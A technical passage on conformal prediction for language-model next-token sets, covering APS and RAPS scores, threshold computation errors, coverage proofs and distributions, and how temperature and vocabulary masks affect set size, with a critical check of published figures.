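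Researchers sometimes fit a temperature on the same calibration data they use to set the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this in their ImageNet experiments, and APS still covered 90.0% of cases with most of their classifiers. They used separate data to choose the strength of their penalty. For language models, there is little reason to take even this small risk to coverage, because more text is easy to find.

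### Sets without a random draw

Randomised sets are sometimes empty, as in the earlier context where one token had 97% of the probability. A text generator cannot draw a token from an empty set, and an empty list of suggestions does not help a translator. Many implementations therefore omit the random number, but they differ in how they treat the token at which the running total of probability crosses the threshold.

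One rule keeps the tokens whose deterministic score is at most $\hat q$, which leaves out the crossing token, the one that takes the cumulative probability past $\hat q$. The top-p rule with $p = \hat q$ includes that token. Suppose calibration with deterministic scores had also produced a threshold of 0.93. After "The capital of France is", the first rule keeps four tokens with a total probability of 0.90, and the top-p rule keeps five with a total of 0.95. In a context where the top token has a probability of 0.97, the first rule returns an empty set and the top-p rule returns the top token.

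The formula in Angelopoulos and Bates's tutorial includes the token that takes the cumulative probability across the threshold, "to avoid zero-size sets", but the tutorial's Python code leaves that token out. Ulmer and colleagues include it for the same reason as the formula, and Ravfogel and colleagues simply use top-p with the new threshold.

Deterministic scores are calibrated for the first rule, so that rule has the promised coverage. Its empty sets count as misses, so the 10% of misses that the user accepts can occur mostly in contexts where the model is most certain. The top-p rule avoids empty sets in these contexts, but its coverage is higher than the user asked for.

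The difference can be large. Suppose the model's probabilities are correct, 92% of contexts look like the eight-token example, and in the other 8% the top token has a probability of 0.999. With a 90% target and plenty of calibration data, the threshold for deterministic scores is 0.98.

| Rule | Threshold | Set size, eight-token contexts | Set size, near-certain contexts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
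| Score at most the threshold | 0.98 | 6 | 0 | 90.2% |
| Top-p, with the crossing token | 0.98 | 6 | 1 | 98.2% |
| Mass above at most the threshold | 0.82 | 4 | 1 | 90.8% |

The last row avoids both problems by calibrating the same kind of set that the user will see. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the general method, which takes any family of sets that grow with a parameter and chooses the smallest value at which the sets contain the reference token in at least $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ of the calibration examples. For sets that include the crossing token, each token's score is the total probability of the tokens ranked above it, excluding its own. This amounts to setting every $U$ in the pseudocode to 0. The top token then always scores 0, so no set is empty, and the guarantee still holds because calibration and prediction use the same score.

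Even this rule can exceed the target, because a single token sometimes holds more than 90% of the probability, as Ravfogel and colleagues observe.

A threshold computed from randomised scores is safe to use with the top-p rule, because the top-p set contains every token that the randomised set would contain. The first rule needs a threshold computed from deterministic scores.

### Formulas and code that pick the wrong score

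The original APS paper, by Romano and colleagues, defines the threshold as the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(1+n) \rceil$th "largest value" among the calibration scores, which could lead an implementer to count down from the largest score instead of up from the smallest. The threshold would then be the 18th largest of the 19 scores, 0.18, and the resulting sets would contain the reference token about 10% of the time. After "The capital of France is", 64% of the sets would be empty, because "Paris" scores $0.5\,U$ and would qualify only when $U$ is at most 0.36.

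The rest of the paper shows that they mean the 18th score in ascending order. They write that the threshold approaches $1-\alpha$ with a perfect model and plenty of data. Counting down from the top would make it approach $\alpha$ instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues also write "largest" in their algorithm, but in their proof they call the same score the "smallest value" of that rank. In their textbook, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explicitly say to sort the scores in increasing order first.

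Another error concerns where the rounding brackets go. Statistical software usually expects a quantile level between 0 and 1 instead of a position, so authors divide the position by $n$. The correct level and the misprinted one look much alike:

$$\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left\lceil \frac{(n+1)(1-\alpha)}{n} \right\rceil$$

For the 19 scores, the correct level is 18/19. The misprinted formula rounds 18/19 up to 1, and the quantile at level 1 is the largest score, 0.97. The same happens for every $\alpha$, as long as the calibration set has at least the minimum size. With thousands of scores, the largest score is usually very close to 1, so the sets would contain most of the vocabulary whatever coverage the user chose.

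Ravfogel and colleagues and Ulmer and colleagues both print the second formula, but Ravfogel and colleagues almost certainly did not use it to compute their thresholds. They divided their positions into ten equal groups by entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, and found that the threshold moved closer to 0.9 as entropy rose. The second formula would have selected the largest of some 24,600 scores in each group, which would have been close to 1 in every group.

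Ulmer and colleagues tested the entropy-group method as a baseline with a 90% target. It covered between 99.0% and 99.98% of reference tokens, with sets that averaged 88% to 99% of the vocabulary. The researchers attribute the excess coverage and large sets to the method's calibration on unrelated pieces of text. They may be right, but thresholds set at the maximum would produce the same pattern, and correct thresholds should give coverage near 90% unless the calibration and test texts differ considerably. Including the crossing token cannot explain the result, because it adds only one token to each set. The figures are therefore weak evidence against the entropy-group method.

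Even with the correct level, a library function can return the wrong score. The code in the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates passes the level to the quantile function of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, with the option "higher". This option multiplies the level by $n-1$ and rounds up to get a position, counting from zero. For the 19 scores, 18/19 × 18 is about 17.05, which rounds up to position 18. That is the 19th score, 0.97, instead of the 18th, so the sets cover about 95% instead of 90%. With 1,000 examples, the same error picks the 902nd score instead of the 901st, which barely changes the coverage.

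Asking NumPy's quantile function for the plain 90% quantile is worse, because it makes the threshold too low. By default, NumPy interpolates between neighbouring scores and returns 0.914, which guarantees only 85% coverage. The option "inverted_cdf" with the level 18/19 gives the correct 0.93. Sorting the scores and taking the $k$th one directly is simpler. Python counts from zero, so the 18th score has index 17.

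## Why does the coverage guarantee hold, and how exact is it?

The guarantee holds because the new reference token's score is equally likely to fall in any position among the calibration scores. With 19 calibration scores there are 20 possible positions, and a threshold at the 18th score accepts 18 of them, so coverage is 18/20, or 90%. This figure is an average over possible calibration sets. A user who draws 19 examples once and keeps that threshold could easily have a true coverage of 80% or 97%.

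### The proof by ranks

The proof assumes that the $n$ calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, although these are not independent. Neighbouring tokens in a text are usually not exchangeable.

1. Score all $n+1$ reference tokens with the same model, settings and formula. Since every example gets the same treatment, the scores are exchangeable too. For the randomised score, each example needs its own independent draw of $U$.
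2. Sort the $n+1$ scores, and suppose for now that no two are equal. The new score is equally likely to be in any of the $n+1$ places, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$.
3. The user doesn't know the new score and takes the threshold from the $n$ calibration scores alone, but this changes nothing. If the new score is among the $k$ smallest of all, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, so the $k$th calibration score lies above it. If it is not, at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, and the threshold is one of them.
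4. The set contains the reference token exactly when the token's score is at most the threshold. Therefore

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Ties between scores can only raise coverage. If we imagine breaking them at random, the new score is still among the first $k$ with probability $k/(n+1)$, and whenever it is, the set contains the token. The set also contains the token when its score equals the threshold but the tie-break places it after the first $k$.

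Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain this another way, by imagining the 20 examples in a bag with no record of which one is new. The probability that the new example has one of the two highest scores is then 2/20.

The same procedure can be written as a statistical test of each candidate token, as Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, explain. The test asks whether the new context, completed with the candidate, looks exchangeable with the calibration examples. Its p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the candidate's, counting the candidate itself:

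$$p(v) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x, v)\}}{n+1}$$

The prediction set keeps every token with a p-value above $\alpha$. In the earlier example with 19 calibration scores, "in" had a score of 0.920. Two calibration scores are at least that high, so its p-value is 3/20 = 0.15 and it stays in the set. "Not" had a score of 0.962, so its p-value is 2/20 = 0.10 and it is excluded. The threshold of 0.93 gave the same result. A token's p-value is not the probability that it comes next. "Paris" has a p-value of 0.90 although the model gives it a probability of 0.50, and the p-values of the eight tokens add up to far more than 1.

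### What the proof does not need

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, which is why even the random scores in the earlier example gave 90% coverage. Romano and colleagues note that coverage holds whatever the quality of the classifier, so the model doesn't have to be good or its probabilities calibrated. The proof also doesn't depend on grammar, meaning or the labels being tokens, so it applies equally to image classes.

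There is also no approximation for large samples. The inequality holds for 9 calibration examples as it does for 9 million.

The model's training text need not resemble the calibration text. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates require only that the calibration examples and the new example be exchangeable conditional on the training data. For example, a hospital can calibrate a web-trained model on its own letters, and the guarantee will hold for further letters of the same kind.

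### How far coverage can exceed the target

Without ties, coverage is exactly $k/(n+1)$. Rounding $k$ up to a whole number adds less than one place, which gives an upper bound as well:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

For a 90% target, coverage is exactly 90% with 19 calibration examples, 90.5% with 20 and 92.3% with 25. With 3,000 it is 90.003%, so in practice the excess over the target matters only for very small calibration sets.

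The upper bound on coverage requires that scores not tie. The randomised score prevents ties except among tokens with zero probability, so Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that every label has a positive probability. They need this assumption only for the upper bound. At the very low temperatures where ResNet18's coverage rose above the target, rounding had set some probabilities to zero, which violated the assumption.

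Deterministic scores tie whenever the same context and token recur, as they do in licence notices and other boilerplate. If a token's score is the total probability of the tokens ranked above it, and the top-ranked token is correct in 93% of positions, then 93% of the scores tie at 0, and coverage is at least 93% even when the user asked for 90%.

Ties matter only at the threshold. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates bounds how far coverage can exceed $1-\alpha$ by the expected share of all $n+1$ scores that equal their $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. For a 90% target, if 1% of scores share that value on average, coverage is at most 91%.

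### What the 90% averages over

Tibshirani and colleagues describe the probability in the guarantee as "over everything that is random", which for APS means the draw of the calibration set, the new context and its reference token, and the random numbers in the scores. If a thousand users each draw 19 calibration examples, compute a threshold and build one set for one new context, about 900 of the sets will contain the reference token. This 90% is an average, so it is a poor guide to any particular context, and coverage for some kinds of token can be far lower.

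A single user who computes one threshold and builds a thousand sets is in a different position, because all the sets share whatever luck went into that threshold. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, points out that hits and misses therefore depend on each other even when the examples are independent. If the sets have contained the reference token in $h$ of the first $m$ new positions, the probability that the next set will contain it is

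$$\frac{k+h}{n+m+1}.$$

This again follows from the ranks, because the next score has $n+m+1$ possible places among the scores seen so far, and $k+h$ of those places are at or below the threshold.

Suppose 80 of the first 100 sets contained the actual next token. With 19 calibration examples, the probability that the next set will contain its token is 98/120, or 82%, so 90% is no longer the right figure to quote. With 3,000 calibration examples, the probability is 2,781/3,101, or 89.7%, because the 20 misses are then much more likely to be due to bad luck than to a low threshold.

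### Coverage with one calibration set

Once the calibration set is fixed, coverage is the share of all possible new reference tokens that score at or below the threshold. To find how this share varies from one calibration set to another, replace each score by its percentile among all possible scores. A score of 0.93 becomes 0.90, for example, if 90% of reference tokens score no higher. When the examples are independent and the scores continuous, these percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores themselves. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) uses this step for a short derivation. Coverage is thus the $k$th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, which has a Beta distribution:

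$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad f(c) = \frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\; c^{\,k-1}(1-c)^{\,n-k}$$

The powers reflect the fact that $k-1$ of the numbers lie below $c$ and $n-k$ above it. The mean is $k/(n+1)$, in agreement with the rank proof, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}}.$$

With 19 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. With 3,000 examples, it follows Beta(2701, 300), and the standard deviation falls to 0.55 points.

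| Calibration examples | Position of threshold | Standard deviation (points) | Coverage for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 | 74.0% to 98.7% |
| 100 | 91 | 3.0 | 83.6% to 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.95 | 88.1% to 91.8% |
| 3,000 | 2,701 | 0.55 | 88.9% to 91.1% |

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives an equivalent result in terms of the binomial distribution, which is convenient when $n$ is small. Coverage falls below $c$ when at least $k$ of the $n$ percentiles are below $c$. With 19 examples, the chance that coverage is below 80% is $19 \times 0.8^{18} \times 0.2 + 0.8^{19}$, or about 8%, so about one user in twelve would miss at least twice as many tokens as intended.

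Marques uses the Beta distribution to tabulate how many calibration examples a user needs. For coverage to be within one percentage point of a 90% target with 95% probability, the user needs 3,448 examples. Coverage within five points needs 128, and coverage within half a point needs 13,821.

Even with thousands of examples, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage slightly below 90%. Someone who wants at least 90% from their particular calibration set can choose a higher threshold. With 3,000 examples, using the 2,728th score instead of the 2,701st gives at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets, and raises average coverage to 90.9%. Vovk also gives a simpler rule, which he calls somewhat crude: lower $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{-\ln\delta/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With 3,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this means aiming for 92.2% coverage. A calibration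 set needs at least 29 examples to guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence, because with fewer, even the largest score is too low a threshold more than 5% of the time.

These results require more than exchangeability. If a fixed pool of 20 examples is shuffled, with 19 used for calibration and the last for prediction, the average coverage is 90%. But the 19 calibration examples determine which example is left, so the coverage for that calibration set is either 0 or 100%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates therefore assume independent examples from one distribution. Marques derives the same Beta distribution for the long-run coverage of exchangeable sequences that can be extended indefinitely.

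### How to judge a reported coverage figure

A published figure contains a second source of noise, because researchers measure coverage on a finite test set. With $m$ independent test examples, the measured share varies around the true coverage with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/m}$. The variances add up:

$$\text{standard deviation} \approx \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{1}{n+2}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

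Kotla and Kotla used 3,000 calibration and 2,000 test examples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Measured coverage has a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points from the calibration sample and 0.67 from the test sample, or 0.87 combined. If a correct procedure has a 90% target, its measured coverage should therefore fall between 88.3% and 91.7% about 95% of the time.

The paper's 91.2% coverage for standard APS is 1.4 standard deviations above the target, and the 89.7% for its own method, which combines a mask with a low temperature, is 0.3 below it, so both are consistent with the target. The paper's error margins for these figures, 1.3 and 1.4 points, are about what test noise alone would give. They are suitable for judging how well one particular threshold covers, but too narrow for checking whether a method meets its target.

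Kotla and Kotla also report coverage of 76.4%, almost 16 standard deviations too low, for a version that lowers the temperature to 0.1 without a mask. They conclude that temperature adjustment on the full vocabulary "fails to maintain coverage", but the rank proof shows that a fixed temperature cannot break the guarantee if the user calibrates at the same temperature, as they say they did. Ties would raise coverage. They chose the temperature from five values on the calibration data, but by the limit of Zeng and colleagues this could lower coverage by at most about 3 points on average, and the shortfall is about 14. An error in the procedure is more likely. Using a threshold calibrated at temperature 1 would lower coverage, since lowering the temperature raises the scores. Rounding might also lower it, because at such a low temperature many scores differ from 1 by less than the computer can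 represent. The same doubt applies to the 72.3% they report for their own method at a temperature of 0.05.

Coverage figures from small test sets are nearly useless for such checks, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) also notes. With 100 test examples, the test noise is 3 points, so a reported 85% would not be concerning. The noise is larger than the formula implies if the test tokens come from only a few new documents.

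A more precise check is to pool the calibration and test examples, split the pool at random many times, and average the coverage. Over 100 splits of the sizes used here, the noise in the average falls to about 0.09 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates advise comparing the result with a simulation, and suspect a faulty implementation if the two disagree. Random splitting makes the examples exchangeable, so the average should be close to 90% for any model and any text. An average of 90% therefore shows that the program works, but it isn't evidence that the sets will reach 90% coverage on text from other sources.

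### Why good coverage proves little

A method can reach any coverage target without using the context. For example, a method that returns the whole vocabulary nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage. Vovk therefore lists two separate aims for conformal predictors, validity (reaching the target) and efficiency (keeping the sets small).

Methods calibrated to the same coverage differ mainly in the size of their sets and in where their misses occur. Standard APS and Kotla and Kotla's method both have coverage statistically indistinguishable from 90%, but because they score tokens differently, the first averaged 847 tokens per set and the second 4.3. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data, a conformal predictor that scores each label as one divided by its true probability gives the smallest sets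 on average. When the model's probabilities are correct, LAC orders tokens the same way as this score.

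## Why do the sets run to hundreds of tokens, and what makes them smaller?

APS sets are large because the threshold is often close to 1, and the last few percent of a language model's probability is spread over hundreds or thousands of tokens. A user can make the sets smaller by masking tokens, lowering the temperature, penalising low-ranked tokens or switching to another score. If the user recalibrates after the change, average coverage stays at the target, but the sets miss the correct token in different contexts than before.

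### What the last few percent of probability cost

Kotla and Kotla measured how Gemma-2B spreads its probability over tokens after each of 2,000 question-answering prompts. The table is based on their averages, expressed as shares of the probability held by the top 1,000 tokens.

| Ranks | Share of probability | Tokens per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 84.7% | 0.1 |
| 11 to 100 | 11.5% | 8 |
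| 101 to 1,000 | 3.8% | 237 |

With this average distribution, a threshold of 0.90 requires between 10 and 100 tokens. Beyond the hundredth token, each additional percentage point of probability requires more than 200 tokens on average. Their experiment used a threshold of 0.9847.

The threshold is this high partly because reference tokens can rank deep in the tail. If more than 10% of them come after the first 98% of the model's probability, the threshold for a 90% target must be above 0.98. That threshold applies to every context, including those where the model ranked the reference token third. If the model's probabilities were correct, only 2% of reference tokens would fall that far down, so a share above 10% means the model is overconfident.

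Human writers sometimes use tokens that a model ranks low. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) argues that restricting which tokens a text generator can draw systematically excludes tokens of the kind that people choose.

The deterministic score can also push the threshold towards 1 even when no reference token ranks low, because a token that the model is nearly certain of gets a score close to 1. Sets in hard contexts then need hundreds of tokens to reach the threshold that the easy contexts produced.

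Some sets are long because the text could continue in many ways. After "My favourite book is", thousands of tokens are possible, and a short set would often miss the one in the text. An average size can also hide a mix of small and very large sets. The thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows that some plain nucleus sets for German–English translation were small, but most of the coverage came from sets of 60,000 to 80,000 tokens.

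### The noisy tail and the rank penalty

Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same problem in 2020 in image classifiers with only 1,000 classes. They attributed it to the mostly random ranking of improbable classes. Suppose 500 classes each have a true probability of about 0.0001, and the model's estimates differ from this only by noise. If the correct class is one of them, it is equally likely to have any rank within the group, so APS has to include half the group on average to reach it. When enough calibration examples are like this, the sets become large for all inputs.

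Their remedy, regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), adds a penalty for low rank to the APS score. If $r$ is the rank of token $v$, the score becomes

$$s_{\text{RAPS}}(x, v, U) = A(x, v) + U \cdot \hat p(v \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \max(0,\; r - k_{\text{reg}}).$$

The first $k_{\text{reg}}$ ranks carry no penalty, and each later rank adds $\lambda$ to it. In the average Gemma distribution, the APS score rises by only 0.038 between ranks 100 and 1,000. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalty rises by 0.9 over the same ranks, so it almost entirely determines where the set ends.

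The threshold comes from the penalised scores of the calibration examples, so the coverage guarantee still holds. RAPS leaves out some reference tokens that would take hundreds of extra candidates to reach. It offsets these misses by including a few more candidates in contexts where the next-ranked token has a real chance of being correct.

Set sizes fell sharply on ImageNet. All the methods in the table below have 90% coverage. "Fixed length" means a list of the $k$ most probable classes, with the same $k$ (give or take one) for every image.

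| Classifier | APS | Fixed length | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 19.7 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 10.4 | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| Inception | 89.1 | 6.30 | 5.32 |

Most of the reduction in set size comes from truncating the long sets, since a fixed list that does not depend on the image is nearly as short as a RAPS set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with $\lambda = 1$ and a suitable $k_{\text{reg}}$, a RAPS set never contains a class outside the fixed list, which is not true of APS.

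The long sets were also rare. With ResNet-152, 58% of the APS sets held at most one class and fewer than 3% held more than 100. The largest sets contained the true class 97% of the time and the smallest only 88%, so many of the labels in the largest sets only raised coverage above the target. A light penalty of 0.001 brought the largest sets down to 90% coverage. A penalty of 0.1 was too strong, because sets of seven to ten classes then contained the true class only 71% of the time. The best penalty for images does not indicate the best one for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a user should choose it on separate data.

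### From 847 tokens to four

Kotla and Kotla used 5,000 examples from SQuAD, in which each answer is a phrase from a given passage. The prompt contained the passage, the question and the word "Answer:", and the reference token was the first token of the answer. Predicting this token is easier than predicting ordinary text because the passage contains it.

One method masks 1,847 control, reserved and non-printing tokens, along with 198,432 tokens whose probability never exceeded 0.00001 in a separate validation set of 1,000 examples. It rescales the probabilities of the remaining 55,721 tokens to sum to one and sharpens them with a temperature of 0.1.

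| Method, 90% target | Coverage | Mean size | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard APS | 91.2% | 847 | 612 |
| Mask only | 90.8% | 142 | 98 |
| Temperature 0.1 only | 76.4% | 3.1 | 2 |
| Mask and temperature 0.1 | 89.7% | 4.3 | 3 |

Lowering the temperature with the mask in place made the sets smaller. The average set had 142 tokens at temperature 1, 34.2 at 0.5, 8.7 at 0.2 and 4.3 at 0.1, while coverage stayed between 89.7% and 90.8%. At 0.05, the average fell to 1.8 tokens and coverage fell to 72.3%.

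The sets are short enough to read. For "The atomic number of oxygen is", the set contained "8", "eight" and "the". The set for a prompt about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle had twelve tokens, including "position" and "momentum" but also "you" and "certain".

Finally, they tested the method on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, predicting the token after 256 tokens of context. With the settings from SQuAD, coverage was 88.4% and the sets averaged 6.7 tokens. After recalibration on WikiText, coverage rose to 90.1% and the average fell to 5.9 tokens.

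### Do the published figures fit together?

Several of these figures contradict each other, which makes the headline reduction from 847 to 4.3 unreliable as a measurement.

Kotla and Kotla report that on average 3,247 tokens have a probability above 0.00001. At least 2,247 of these must rank below the top 1,000, and together they hold at least 2,247 × 0.00001, or about 2.2%, of the probability. But they also report that all tokens below rank 1,000 hold a total of only 0.031%, about one-seventieth of that minimum. The two figures would be consistent if the total was a fraction, 0.031 (3.1%), misprinted as a percentage.

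The average set of 847 tokens fits neither figure:

- If 3,247 is right, the sets should be larger. At a threshold of 0.9847, the tokens after the one that crosses the threshold share at most 1.53% of the probability, so at most 1,530 of them can be above 0.00001. The sets must then average at least 3,247 − 1,531 = 1,716 tokens.
- If 0.031% is right, the sets should be smaller. Ranks 101 to 1,000 hold about 3.8% of the probability, and the threshold requires only the first 2.3 points of it. Because probabilities fall with rank, this takes at most about 60% of those 900 tokens. The sets would then average at most about 650 tokens, and variation between contexts doesn't raise this limit.

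The low-temperature results have a different problem. Their coverage of 76.4% or 72.3% is too low for a threshold recomputed at the same temperature, but a threshold kept from a different temperature would explain it. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) notes that a new temperature changes how a model generates its scores, even when the checkpoint, prompts and data stay the same.

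The mask also seems unlikely to have restored coverage. A temperature of 0.1 raises the ratio between two probabilities to the tenth power. If a masked token has a probability of 0.00001 and the top token has 0.10, their ratio falls from 0.0001 to $10^{-40}$, and all 198,432 such tokens together hold less than $10^{-34}$ of the probability. Removing them changes the scores by too little for a computer to register. The sets should therefore have been almost the same with and without the mask, but their size was 4.3 tokens with 89.7% coverage when the mask was used and 3.1 tokens with 76.4% coverage when it wasn't.

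It is also unclear how Kotla and Kotla chose the temperature. They write that they used the calibration set to find the smallest prediction sets that maintained coverage. But the threshold is the 2,701st of 3,000 calibration scores, so at least 90% of the calibration examples are covered at any temperature, and the calibration set could not have shown that coverage fails at a temperature of 0.05. They must have either looked at other data, perhaps the test set, or computed the threshold in some other way.

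Their coverage figures by confidence show that some sets are empty. In 847 of the 2,000 test cases (the average set size is also 847, by coincidence), the model gave the reference token a probability above 0.5, and the sets contained that token 91.3% of the time. A token with more than half the probability ranks first, so it has the lowest deterministic score in the vocabulary. If its score is above the threshold, so is every other token's. The sets in the remaining 8.7% of these cases, about 74, must therefore have been empty even though the model's first choice was correct. Scoring each token by the total probability of the tokens ranked above it, excluding its own, would have avoided this.

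On WikiText, the sets shrank after recalibration while coverage rose. A change in threshold alone can't explain this if the mask, temperature and test passages stayed the same, because raising the threshold can only add tokens, and larger sets must cover at least as much. Recalibration may also have changed the temperature or the mask, or the two results may come from different passages. The 88.4% coverage is within two standard deviations of 90%, so it is weak evidence either way about whether coverage drops on new text.

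The results for temperatures from 1 to 0.1 are still credible. As the temperature falls over this range, the sets shrink a great deal while coverage barely changes. Experiments on image classifiers showed the same pattern.

### What a vocabulary mask can do

The reported fall in set size from 847 tokens to 142 comes from the mask alone. But masking would leave every set unchanged if the masked tokens ranked below everything in the set and held 1% of the probability in every context. Removing them and rescaling the rest would divide every remaining score by 0.99, and the threshold, which is one of those scores, would grow by the same factor.

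A mask can shrink the sets by removing tokens that were in them. But tokens with a probability below 0.00001 rank below about 3,200 others on average, so few of them can have been in sets of 847 tokens.

The mask can also change set sizes if it removes more probability in some contexts than in others. Sets shrink in contexts that lose more than the context that determines the threshold. In the average Gemma distribution, shrinking the set from 847 tokens to 142 gives up roughly one or two percentage points of probability. To account for that reduction, the probability removed by the mask would have to differ between contexts by about that much, dozens of times the 0.031% that Kotla and Kotla report for the whole tail.

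The improvement may come from the 1,847 tokens that they removed for structural reasons. Their filter removes tokens made up entirely of control characters, which technically include line breaks. A model might well assign a high probability to a line break after "Answer:". Masking a token with a large probability that varies from prompt to prompt could change the sets considerably. If this happened, the long tail of rare tokens had little to do with the improvement.

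A mask can also remove the reference token, which lowers the coverage guarantee. Kotla and Kotla prove that coverage is at least $(1-\alpha)\,p$, where $p$ is the probability that the reference token survives the mask. They take $p$ to be 1 because every reference token in the 1,000 validation examples survived. This is limited evidence, because a true share of 99.7% would produce the same result about one time in twenty, and they had used the same examples to choose the mask.

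The guarantee doesn't need this assumption. The user can give every masked token an infinite score, both in calibration and in new contexts, just as with tokens missing from a top-20 list. The score is still a fixed function of the context and the token, so the rank proof applies to the full vocabulary. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration examples have masked reference tokens. The threshold is still the 901st smallest score, but only 980 scores are finite, so the sets cover about 92% of the unmasked reference tokens and 90% of all reference tokens. A mask that removes more reference tokens therefore makes the sets larger but doesn't lower their overall coverage.

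Kotla and Kotla's published algorithm already comes close to this. It sets the probability of masked tokens to zero, then adds up the probabilities of all tokens at least as probable as the reference token. If the reference token is masked, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, so its score is 1. As long as the threshold is below 1, this has the same effect as an infinite score, and the method has full 90% coverage without any assumption about $p$.

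### Lower temperatures

In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues reduced the average APS set of the image classifier VGG16 from 20 classes to 5 by lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5. They also developed a way to choose the temperature by minimising, on separate data, the squared difference between the threshold and the score of the true class. Across six ImageNet classifiers, this method gave temperatures between about 0.5 and 0.8 and reduced the average set from 11.0 classes to 5.0, while coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 90%.

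The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. It shows that an upper limit on the average set size falls with the temperature, which doesn't prove that the size itself falls. The proof also assumes that the distributions of scores at two temperatures differ by some minimum amount at every score. This can't be true at the top of the scale, where both distributions reach 1.

A simpler way to see the effect is to look at very low temperatures. Number the logits from largest to smallest, $z_1, z_2$ and so on. The deterministic score of the token at rank $k$ is 1 minus the probability of everything below it, and at a low temperature nearly all of that belongs to the next token down:

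$$1 - s_k = \frac{\sum_{j>k} e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} \approx e^{-(z_1 - z_{k+1})/T}$$

The set therefore contains the token at rank $k$ when

$$z_1 - z_{k+1} \le T \ln\frac{1}{1-\hat q}.$$

The right-hand side is the same in every context, so APS now includes a token if the next most probable token's logit is within a fixed distance of the top logit. Thousands of improbable tokens no longer add up to much probability. If one token has a probability of 0.5 at temperature 1 and 5,000 others have 0.0001 each, the 5,000 together hold half of the probability, but at temperature 0.5 they hold only 0.02%. The formula also explains the empty sets in confident contexts, because APS leaves out the top token whenever the second token's logit is too far below the top logit.

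At extremely low temperatures, rounding reverses the gain, as it did with ResNet18 below a temperature of 0.2.

Calibrating the model's confidence usually makes the sets larger, because overconfident classifiers need a temperature above 1. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer raised the temperature of a ResNet50 to 1.52 to calibrate it on CIFAR-100. The average APS set grew from 5.31 classes to 9.14, with marginal coverage within 0.1 points of the target before and after. In *LATA* (2026), APS and RAPS sets also grew with the temperature for medical models that combine images and text, while LAC sets hardly changed. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) found that temperature scaling did not consistently shrink the sets.

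In Dabah and Tirer's CIFAR-100 example, raising the temperature made the sets larger but brought coverage closer to 90% for the 5% of classes that were furthest from it. The average deviation for these classes fell from 12.6 points to 9.0. Lowering the temperature to get smaller sets should have the opposite effect, with more of the misses concentrated in a few classes.

*Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* has less evidence for language models than its abstract implies by saying the method works "especially with LLMs". The researchers put a trainable classifier on top of two frozen models, BERT and GPT-Neo-1.3B, and sorted texts into news topics or DBpedia categories. With GPT-Neo, the average APS set fell from 2.02 to 1.91 topics on the news data and from 3.17 to 2.18 categories on DBpedia. These reductions are smaller than most of those on ImageNet. The tasks also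 have only a handful of labels, so they lack the long tail of a token vocabulary. The main evidence for next-token sets is still the temperature series for Gemma-2B.

### LAC and scores based on rank

LAC avoids the accumulation problem because it never adds up probabilities. It keeps every token whose probability is above a fixed cutoff, so with a cutoff of 0.01, no set can have more than 100 tokens. Dabah and Tirer compared the scores at 90% coverage, before changing the temperature. "Deviation" is again the average for the 5% of classes furthest from the target.

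| Classifier | Measure | LAC | RAPS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Average size | 1.95 | 2.71 | 6.34 |
| | Deviation (points) | 23.1 | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | Average size | 1.62 | 2.88 | 5.31 |
| | Deviation (points) | 13.9 | 11.7 | 12.6 |

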